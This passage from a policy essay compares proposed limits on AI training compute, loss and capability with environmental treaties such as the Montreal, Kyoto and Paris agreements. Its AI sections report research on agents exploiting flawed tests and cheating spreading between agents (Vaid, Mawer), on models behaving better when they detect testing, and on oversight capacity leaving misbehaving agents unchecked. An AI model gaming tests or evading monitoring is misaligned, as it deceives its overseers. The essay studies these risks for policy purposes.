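| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities, but Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

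Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, even though the models' capabilities improved rapidly. Since early 2026, loss has fallen about seven times faster than before, without a matching acceleration in the capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain the gap, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Part of the faster fall in loss could also be an artefact, because OpenAI used a small amount of test text.

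Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change the last phase of pretraining, or train the model to do something slightly different from predicting the next token, and then recover the ability with reinforcement learning. Customers would not mind, because they never see the loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the test.

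Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln(0) is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for reasons that might be genuine.

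The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models trained with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. A flaw in the scoring of one practice task can teach a model to chase scores by any means, and Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks. He also reports that four recent Claude models did better with size on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. From smallest to largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, where lower is better.

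Four models from one company are not much evidence, as Kaplan concedes. The model with the best score was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. OpenAI has also found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models that monitor them improve as well.

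Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in four. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39. One that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a loss of 0.69 per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could put together such a text fairly easily.

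Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit despite its faults, as a start that companies could add to. They worry that researchers would continue to discover better algorithms that the limit kept companies from using. If a company then broke the limit, or a rival stole the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without the limit. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, in which case a loss limit would come too late.

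### Measuring capability directly

A capability threshold does not go out of date the way a compute limit does. A rule that forbids any model that can design a pathogen applies however much computation the model took. Kaplan also leans toward measuring capability. He would combine a capability index with tests of whether a model can evade its monitors and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and keep loss as an early warning.

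The difficulty is showing that a model is below the line. METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Once every leading model scores near the top of a test, the test can no longer separate a slightly better model from a far better one. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, is a typical example. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores cannot go much above 93%.

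Companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk cannot exceed some level, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that they are running short of tests that can support such a claim. If a model fails a hard test, it is probably below the threshold, but a pass doesn't show how far above the threshold it is.

METR's best-known measure has no maximum score. It ranks tasks by how long they take a person, and the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, or eightfold a year. But long tasks are expensive to test, since timing a month's work means paying people to do it. METR's update relies on estimates for tasks far longer than its original ones.

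A task's length is also only part of what makes it difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much better at coding, which a computer can check, than at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. A single overall score would hide this difference, and a threshold for dangerous abilities might depend on it. A model that writes excellent attack code but has poor judgement poses a different risk from one that is moderately good at both.

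A model's capability can also rise after testing, without further training, if a company gives it better tools or lets it compute for longer. A model that tested below the threshold may therefore exceed it months later, so a capability limit requires repeated tests with current tools.

### Does harm rise sharply with the amount of AI?

Even with a perfect measure of capability, the relationship between capability and harm would remain uncertain. To find a tipping point in deployment scale, researchers would need to run, say, ten agents, then a thousand, then a hundred thousand, and measure the harm each time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how misbehaviour spreads through groups of agents, but did not compare groups of different sizes in this way.

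Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents solved programming problems, and an automated test with a flaw checked their work. They had instructions not to exploit the flaw and could report it instead. They could also see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In another experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost all of the cheats, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated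 again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

The largest experiments connected 256 agents in a network. After Vaid planted one cheat, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Cheating that spreads from neighbour to neighbour could have a tipping point, as an epidemic does. Suppose an agent that cheats shows its work to *k* others, and each copies it with a probability of 0.4. Each cheat then leads to an average of 0.8 new ones if *k* is 2, so cheating dies out, but 1.2 if *k* is 3, so it spreads. The tipping point depends on how many others see each agent's work. It would be the same in a network of 256 agents as in one of a million, so a limit on the total number of agents would not keep cheating below it. Separating agents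 into small groups might work better.

The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also slowed the spread. The effect may not appear at all outside the laboratory. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the software engineer Mawer (2026) hid an approved cheat in a software project and set Anthropic's coding agent to work on it 200 times. The agent never removed the cheat, but it never copied it either, which suggests a true copying rate below about 1.5% in that setting. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in a team's rules for accepting work. A test of one product in one project cannot refute Vaid, but the two results together make it hard to predict harm from the number of agents.

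Much of the harm from AI may have no tipping point. If one agent in a thousand makes a harmful mistake, twice as many agents make twice as many mistakes. A government could still set a limit on such harm, as scientists did for extinctions, but it would be choosing how much harm to accept.

Oversight could produce a sharper change. Suppose a company can check a million actions by its agents each day. Ten thousand agents that each take a hundred actions a day would use all of that capacity. With twenty thousand agents, half of the actions would go unchecked, and an agent that misbehaved would have a good chance of escaping detection. This threshold moves whenever the company improves its monitoring, so the sensible limit is a ratio of agents to checks.

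The best candidate for a true tipping point is AI that speeds up AI research. Like melting ice, it feeds on itself. Suppose better models make research 10% faster, the models that come out of this extra research add another 5%, the next ones 2.5%, and so on. The total settles at

10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%.

If each round adds as much as the one before, the total grows without limit, so the critical point is where the ratio between one round and the next reaches 1. Nobody has measured that ratio. A heavily redacted METR study, mentioned by Newsroom America, suggested in November 2026 that AI might have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. That estimate describes the speed-up at one moment, which could occur whether the process is levelling off or growing without limit. The ratio depends on compute, because experiments need chips, but also on the quality of the models' ideas. AI's contribution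 to research, which Kaplan suggests tracking, is therefore a closer measure of the danger than any count of FLOP.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, rather than on how capable AI becomes. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. On this view, as on Thomä's, the safe level of AI depends on how well each country has prepared.

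Their argument is strong for harms that arrive gradually or that a country can repair, but weaker for loss of control, since resilience depends on being able to recover. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. METR's finding that models still do badly at judgement supports their caution for now, but does not show how long this weakness will last.

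### A limit with a revision date

No measure available today could support a limit that stays fixed for decades, as the 350 ppm limit on carbon dioxide could. A compute cap might still be useful for a few years if someone kept lowering it. At the sixfold rate, a cap that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall as follows to keep the same level of ability out of reach. The last column uses the earlier assumption that chips run at 40% of full speed.

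| End of year | Cap | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 |
| 2027 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4,800 |
| 2028 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 800 |
| 2029 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 130 |
| 2030 | 7.7 × 10²² FLOP | 22 |

By 2030 the cap would be down to 22 chips, not far above the 16 that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The trend may break before then, since some abilities may need a minimum amount of computation. If it holds, a compute cap would last about four years. MIRI's restrictions on research into better algorithms would extend that, but inspectors would have to police the research as well as the hardware.

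The body that revises the cap would need to publish its method in advance, or every change would look like a concession to whoever lobbied hardest. For example, it could choose a fixed set of AI abilities that the cap is meant to prevent, estimate each year how much compute the best known methods need to produce them, and set the cap below that amount. National statistics offices similarly follow published rules when they update the basket of goods used to measure inflation.

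The cap would also need a margin for the time between reviews. With a sixfold gain each year and annual reviews, it should start at no more than a sixth of the estimate to still be low enough by the next review. Reviews every six months would reduce the margin to a factor of about two and a half. The estimate will be too high if companies keep their best methods secret, so the body would need access to those methods.

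Lowering a cap is harder than leaving it alone, because some company will always have a larger training run planned. If each reduction needed a new agreement, one government could block it and the cap would go out of date. It would be safer for the cap to fall automatically unless governments agreed to stop it.

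## Which environmental limits were kept, and did sanctions make the difference?

No treaty adopts the planetary boundaries as its limits. Negotiators mentioned them in a draft for the UN's Rio+20 summit in 2012 but removed them, partly because some poorer countries feared the idea would distract from economic development. Governments have agreed on their own limits for some of the same processes, and the results have varied widely.

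The limits on ozone-destroying chemicals largely held, but the climate limits mostly did not, even though the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was stiffer than any that members of the ozone treaty have used. Governments set twenty biodiversity targets for 2020, with no penalties for missing them, and fully met none. No global treaty sets a numerical limit on nitrogen use, freshwater use or deforestation.

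### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam until scientists linked them to ozone loss. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions required a full phase-out, by the end of 1995 for industrialised countries and by 2010 for developing ones. The chemicals that first replaced CFCs, called HCFCs, also damage ozone, though less, so they are being phased out too. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* gives the end dates as 2020 for industrialised countries and 2030 for developing ones.

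Each country's cuts are percentages of its own past use. For HCFCs, developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013, then cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and they must end nearly all of it by 2030. Negotiators did not have to agree on how to divide a global total permanently, because every country's share ends at or near zero.

Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, most recently in the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), which the US agency NOAA produced with NASA, the UN and others. Members can then speed up the cuts in any chemical already on the list. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, and the new timetable binds every member after six months without further ratification. The UN's *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the faster cuts that members agreed to in Copenhagen in 1992 as binding on all of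 them in this way. A compute cap that had to fall sixfold every year would need a procedure at least this quick.

Every country has now joined the treaty, and two arrangements encouraged them to do so. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members or buy products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. Poorer countries also received ten to fifteen extra years to comply and help from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023) put the Fund's budget for the next three years at just under $1 billion.

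The trade ban applies to countries that stay out of the treaty. Members that break the rules face a much gentler procedure, which often begins when a government reports its own failure. A committee of ten members works out how to get the country back on schedule. The full meeting of members can then offer help, issue a caution or, as a last step, suspend some of the country's treaty rights.

Russia came closest to facing a real penalty. In 1995 it announced, along with Belarus and Ukraine, that it could not give up CFCs on time. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed it to export CFCs only to a few neighbouring countries and tied aid to its progress. Donors also paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Russia complied several years late, and it took both money and a mild trade restriction to achieve that.

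The ozone layer is slowly recovering. The UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, about a quarter less than the average for 1990 to 2010. NOAA (2026) measured a larger loss this year but attributes it to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

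Compliance is good but not perfect. The treaty exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other products, and some of these leak. These leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Members put off a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, more than a decade after most uses were phased out.

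Members also neglect duties that nobody enforces. They must report every two years on matters such as their research into alternative chemicals. *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, found that no country had done so since Lithuania in 2020.

### The return of CFC-11

Every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to fall gradually as these sources ran out. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen instead.

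The team could tell from the air. The concentration of CFC-11 had been falling by 0.8% a year, and the decline had slowed to about 0.5%. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of the gas, so a slowdown of 0.3 percentage points corresponds to extra emissions of about

0.003 × 5,000,000 = 15,000 tonnes a year.

The published estimate was 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which placed the source in the north, and the team suspected it was in East Asia.

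The Environmental Investigation Agency then went undercover in China, bought chemicals online and tested them. It found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed liquids that factories use to make insulating foam, and accused 18 companies of selling or using the banned chemical. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), some firms had secretly gone back to CFC-11, probably because stricter building standards and the phase-out of an HCFC used in foam had pushed up the price of the legal chemicals.

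Firmer evidence came from stations downwind of China, including one on the South Korean island of Jeju. The stations detect plumes of polluted air, and scientists use weather models to trace each plume back to its source. The treaty's official scientific review, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), put the increase from eastern China at about 7,000 tonnes a year, which was 60% of the global increase, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest, because few parts of the world have stations that can trace emissions like this.

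China's delegation at first called the campaign group's accusations baseless. Within months, inspectors had visited 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten companies, and two illegal production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November 2018 China admitted that its monitoring of these chemicals was "extremely weak". It ran a second round of inspections in 2019, gave inspectors portable detectors and offered rewards to informants.

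Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in 2019, and eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated that the episode would delay the ozone layer's global recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years.

The inspectors found thirty tonnes, less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. That is too little to explain the fall. Most of the illegal producers probably stopped before anyone caught them, or officials closed more sites than they reported. In either case, exposure and the prospect of a raid seem to have reduced emissions more than the raids did.

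The other members of the treaty imposed no formal penalty. Yang concludes that China's quick response calmed the dispute, "ultimately avoiding formal attribution and penalty". The treaty's ordinary procedure was also poorly suited to the case, because it relies mainly on figures that governments report, and illegal factories do not report their production.

The possibility of losing money may have helped. China has received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country, and Japan warned that it might struggle to keep contributing if countries that benefited from the Fund were still producing CFC-11. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that a review of the Fund's procedures could lead to financial penalties. In the end, the Fund's committee welcomed China's measures and its promise of progress reports, according to UNEP's *Statement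 by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*. Nobody can say how much that possibility mattered compared with the embarrassment.

China's own government punished the companies, prosecuting offenders and raising the penalties in 2024. It had little to gain from illegal foam and a good record to protect. A government would have much less reason to stop its most valuable companies from exceeding an AI limit.

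### The Kyoto Protocol

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, on average about 5% below 1990 levels. An "enforcement branch" of ten experts could suspend a country from trading emission permits. It could also deduct 1.3 tonnes from a country's allowance for the next period for every tonne over its limit.

The extra 30% works like interest on a loan. Spread over a five-year period, it comes to about 5.4% a year, since

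1.054⁵ ≈ 1.3.

Deductions from a country's next allowance would have discouraged it from delaying cuts, as long as there was a next allowance. But countries negotiated new limits for each period, so one that expected a deduction could ask for a bigger allowance or refuse to take part. The Kyoto Protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty legally binding, and governments never adopted one.

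Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by the end of the decade they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it was leaving the Protocol, and the environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. Members could withdraw with a year's notice, so Canada was out before anyone could calculate its excess emissions, and it never faced the deduction for them. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and China had no limit under it.

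The enforcement branch was more effective in smaller matters. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from permit trading because the Greek system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece fixed the system, and the branch lifted the suspension that November. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine went through a similar process. Fixing a measurement system costs far less than rebuilding an energy system, and several of these countries wanted to sell permits.

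Every country that remained bound by its Kyoto limit until the first period ended in 2012 met it, some by buying permits from others. This was partly luck, because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990, leaving Russia and its neighbours far below their limits, and the 2008 financial crisis lowered emissions elsewhere. Worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Japan and Russia declined to take on new limits for 2013 to 2020, and the amendment setting other countries' limits for that period did not come into force until the period's last day.

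### The Paris Agreement and the World Court

After Kyoto, governments dropped penalties for missing climate targets. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but the agreement does not require countries to meet their targets.

A committee of twelve experts deals with countries that fail to submit a target or a required report. It can discuss the problem with the government, help it find money and advice, recommend a plan, and publish a finding that the country has not met the requirement. It cannot judge whether a target is strict enough or whether the country met it.

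Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, although the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. About 95% of members missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets. In November 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept all their promises. When countries signed the agreement, the projection was 3 to 3.5°C.

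Some of this improvement would have happened without a treaty, because solar panels and batteries became far cheaper. It is hard to separate the effect of falling prices from that of the Paris Agreement, which may itself have helped to lower prices by giving investors reason to expect that demand would grow. Even so, the improvement falls well short of the goal. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. A single year does not count as a breach, since the goal refers to an average over decades.

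The latest annual climate summit, COP31 in the Turkish city of Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without its main agreement. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) blames divisions over fossil fuels and climate science. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for a campaign group critical of rich countries, largely blames the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. Delegates adopted narrower decisions, including on climate finance and adaptation, but failed to agree on their programme for cutting emissions.

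The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has made it harder for governments to treat climate targets as voluntary. In July 2025 its judges unanimously found that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. The finding came in an advisory opinion that the UN General Assembly had requested after a campaign by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu. The judges based the duty partly on customary law, which also binds countries that have left the climate treaties.

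The judges treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and rejected the view that a country may choose any target it likes. A target has to represent the country's highest possible ambition and be able to contribute to the common goal. A state that fails in its duty may have to change its conduct and pay compensation, if the victim can show a sufficiently direct link between the failure and the damage.

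An ICJ advisory opinion is not binding. A binding judgment requires one state to sue another that has accepted the court's authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. If the loser ignored a judgment, the winner could only turn to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. But judges in national courts can rely on the opinion in cases against their own governments. The 1.5°C limit started as a political goal, and the ICJ has made it a standard for assessing what a country does. An AI limit could acquire legal weight in the same way, although the 1.5°C limit took ten years and a treaty that nearly every state had joined.

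### Threats against a limit

Sanctions can also prevent a limit from being adopted. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, spent years designing rules to reduce them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that 63 member states voted for a draft of the framework in April 2025. The draft would have required ships to emit less per unit of energy from 2028. Owners of ships that missed their targets would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have helped poorer countries clean up their shipping.

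This limit would have been fairly easy to enforce. Every cargo ship has to enter a port, where officials already inspect ships and can detain those that break IMO rules, such as the limit on sulphur in fuel that took effect in 2020.

The American government objected to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) plan, which it called a global carbon tax. In August 2025 four cabinet members, including Rubio and Lutnick, warned other IMO members in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate" if they failed to support it against the plan. The State Department repeated the threat on 10 October, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. The possible measures included sanctions and visa restrictions.

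A week later, Saudi Arabia proposed putting off the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, S&P Global reported. If four of the 57 had voted against it, it would have failed on a tie.

The timing suggests that the threats worked but does not prove it. Oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the framework, some governments may have preferred a delay to a split, and the votes in April and October concerned different questions. But four switched votes would have defeated the motion, so the threats could have decided the outcome by swaying only a few governments.

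Negotiators made little progress in 2026. They ended a session on 1 May without choosing a framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the plan had survived another round in September largely intact. In December, however, members again declined to hold the vote.

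They approved the outline of a weaker compromise instead, although most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the original. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the new outline leaves out the actual emission targets. It would also let companies that miss a target invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

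Arsenio Dominguez, who heads the IMO, defended the decision not to vote, saying members would find it easier to carry out rules they had agreed together. But Simon Kofe, transport minister of the island state of Tuvalu, said his country would consider "taking the fight elsewhere", including to the ICJ (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

### Why did the ozone limit hold?

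| Agreement | Penalties available | Penalties used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Trade ban on non-members; loss of treaty rights for members | Export limits on Russia; none over CFC-11 | Limits largely kept |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1.3 tonnes deducted per excess tonne; suspension from permit trading | Suspensions for poor measurement; no deductions | Remaining members complied; world emissions rose |
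| Paris Agreement | None | None | World not on course for 1.5°C or 2°C |
| Biodiversity targets for 2020 | None | None | None fully met |
| Shipping framework | Charges on ships | None, because the rules never took effect | Not adopted |

The most common explanation for the success with ozone is that substitutes for CFCs were cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the benefits to the United States would have been about $1.4 trillion. No large country has had such a strong economic case for cutting its carbon dioxide emissions.

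However, the substitutes were partly a result of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had mostly stopped its research on alternatives around 1980, when it saw no market for them. It started again in 1986, when limits began to look likely. Negotiators could therefore agree on limits before a substitute was finished, as long as they had reasonable hope of one.

Comparing chemicals under the same treaty provides better evidence than comparing the treaty with climate agreements, because the members and procedures were the same. Farmers had no equally good replacement for methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, and the United States obtained exemptions for about a decade after its 2005 deadline. The CFC-11 breach began when the legal alternative became expensive. Both cases suggest that compliance depends heavily on the price of the substitute.

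It also helped that a few large companies made most of the CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's total. Yang notes that around 50 companies in China produce ozone-depleting chemicals legally, under quotas and frequent inspections, whereas the illegal users of CFC-11 were among the country's many small foam makers. Advanced AI chips have fewer makers than CFCs ever had, but millions of people can download and run an open AI model.

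Poorer countries joined mainly because of the payments. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined after members agreed in 1990 to set up the Fund. The payments were affordable because replacing ozone-depleting chemicals was cheap. A fund that compensated countries for giving up fossil fuels, or the most advanced AI, would have to be far larger.

The trade measures are the hardest to assess because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, about a year before members had to stop buying products containing CFCs from non-members. That fits the view that the ban brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out and sold these products to members. The ban cannot explain why the United States and other early members joined, since they wrote it themselves.

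Clear scientific evidence probably mattered less at the start than people tend to assume. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica and aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements. Those measurements help explain why members replaced a 50% cut with a full phase-out three years later. Scientists have also been confident for decades that emissions are warming the planet, but strong evidence has not been enough to protect the climate.

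A handful of treaties are too few to determine which of these advantages was essential. Five advantages, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and ozone is a single case that had all five to some degree. But a single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The CFC-11 episode shows that a powerful country can return to a limit without formal penalties, and Canada's withdrawal shows that a penalty written into a treaty is not always enough to keep a member to its limit.

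We can't tell from either case whether the ozone limits would have survived without the trade ban and the Fund, because nobody has tried the limits without them. Comparisons between treaties are also biased, because governments write the penalties and accept strict ones most readily when they already expect to comply. Good compliance with a strict treaty may therefore owe little to its penalties.

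## When does a limit enforce itself?

A limit enforces itself when each party does better by keeping to it than by breaking it, as long as the others keep to it too. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked out when this should happen, and economists have tested their answer on students playing for real money. Whether a limit enforces itself depends heavily on how precisely the parties know where the danger begins.

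The usual obstacle is *free riding*. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country would rather leave the cutting to others. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that a tipping point can remove this incentive. If countries know exactly where a catastrophe begins, and it would harm each of them far more than avoiding it would, none of them gains by failing to cut emissions, and a treaty only has to help them coordinate.

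### A threshold that everyone knows

Suppose ten players can each pay up to 20 units into a common fund. If the fund falls short of 150 units, every player loses 30 units and nobody gets a refund.

When each player pays 15, the total is exactly 150. A player who pays less saves at most 15 but brings the fund below the threshold and loses 30. Everyone paying 15 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

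Nobody paying is also an equilibrium, because a single player who paid the maximum of 20 would leave the fund 130 short and lose the 20 as well as the 30. Everyone would rather lose 15 than 30, but each player has to be confident that the others will pay. Drivers face a similar problem when they choose a side of the road. A treaty can solve it by setting a total and a share for each country.

Barrett's treaty can also deter a country from leaving even if it has no formal penalty. In a game with six players, each has €40 and the group must raise €120. If they fail, each keeps, on average, only a tenth of their remaining money. Under a treaty that all six join, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one leaves, the other five do best to pay only €84 between them. The outsider can then pay the last €36 or let everyone fail, and ends up with about €4 either way, rather than €20. If the outsider pays,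 the five who stayed keep €23.20 each.

This works only if the five can commit to paying €84 and no more, and they risk disaster if the outsider misjudges the situation. Barrett justifies assuming that they can commit by citing the custom that states keep the treaties they have joined.

### A threshold somewhere in a range

Now suppose the ten players know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. A fund of 200 is completely safe, and within the range each missing unit adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. An extra unit is therefore worth

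0.01 × 30 = 0.3 to the player who pays it, and

10 × 0.3 = 3 to the whole group.

The unit costs 1, so the group gains from it but the payer does not. If everyone paid 20, each would be better off than if disaster struck. But a player who then paid nothing would save 20 and raise the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, an average loss to that player of only 6. Every player has the same incentive, so no one pays and everyone loses 30. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which the choice that is best for each player leaves all of them worse off.

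The width of the range makes the difference. If the range is *w* units wide, an extra unit is worth 30 ÷ *w* to the player who pays it. Full payment is therefore stable only if

30 ÷ *w* ≥ 1, which means *w* ≤ 30.

Players can tolerate a wider range if they have more to lose. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 40, players who go by averages will make the same choice as if it were certain to be 30.

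Barrett applied this reasoning to the planetary boundary for carbon dioxide, which Rockström's group set at the bottom of a range from 350 to 550 ppm. Even if every government agreed that 350 ppm was the wise limit, each could still gain by leaving the others to keep to it, because going from 350 to 351 ppm adds very little risk. Setting the boundary at the cautious end of the range does not make the risk rise sharply at that point. Barrett jokingly suggested solving the problem with a doomsday machine programmed to cause a catastrophe at a set concentration.

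### What players did in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the six-player version in 2008. Each student had €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a fund in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. A group that failed to reach €120 had a 90% chance of losing everything its members had left. Five of ten groups succeeded. When the chance of losing the money was 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. At 10%, refusing to pay was a sensible gamble, since a player who gave nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for one who paid a fair share.

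Barrett blamed the failures at 90% on the ban on communication. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) let some groups make nonbinding pledges of what they would pay. These pledges raised the number of successful groups from five to seven out of ten. When half the players started with more money than the others, pledges raised the number from two to six.

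Unequal groups did well when the richer players paid more from the start. Afterwards, 90% of the poorer players but only 62% of the richer ones agreed that the rich should pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped willing players to persevere but did not sway committed free riders.

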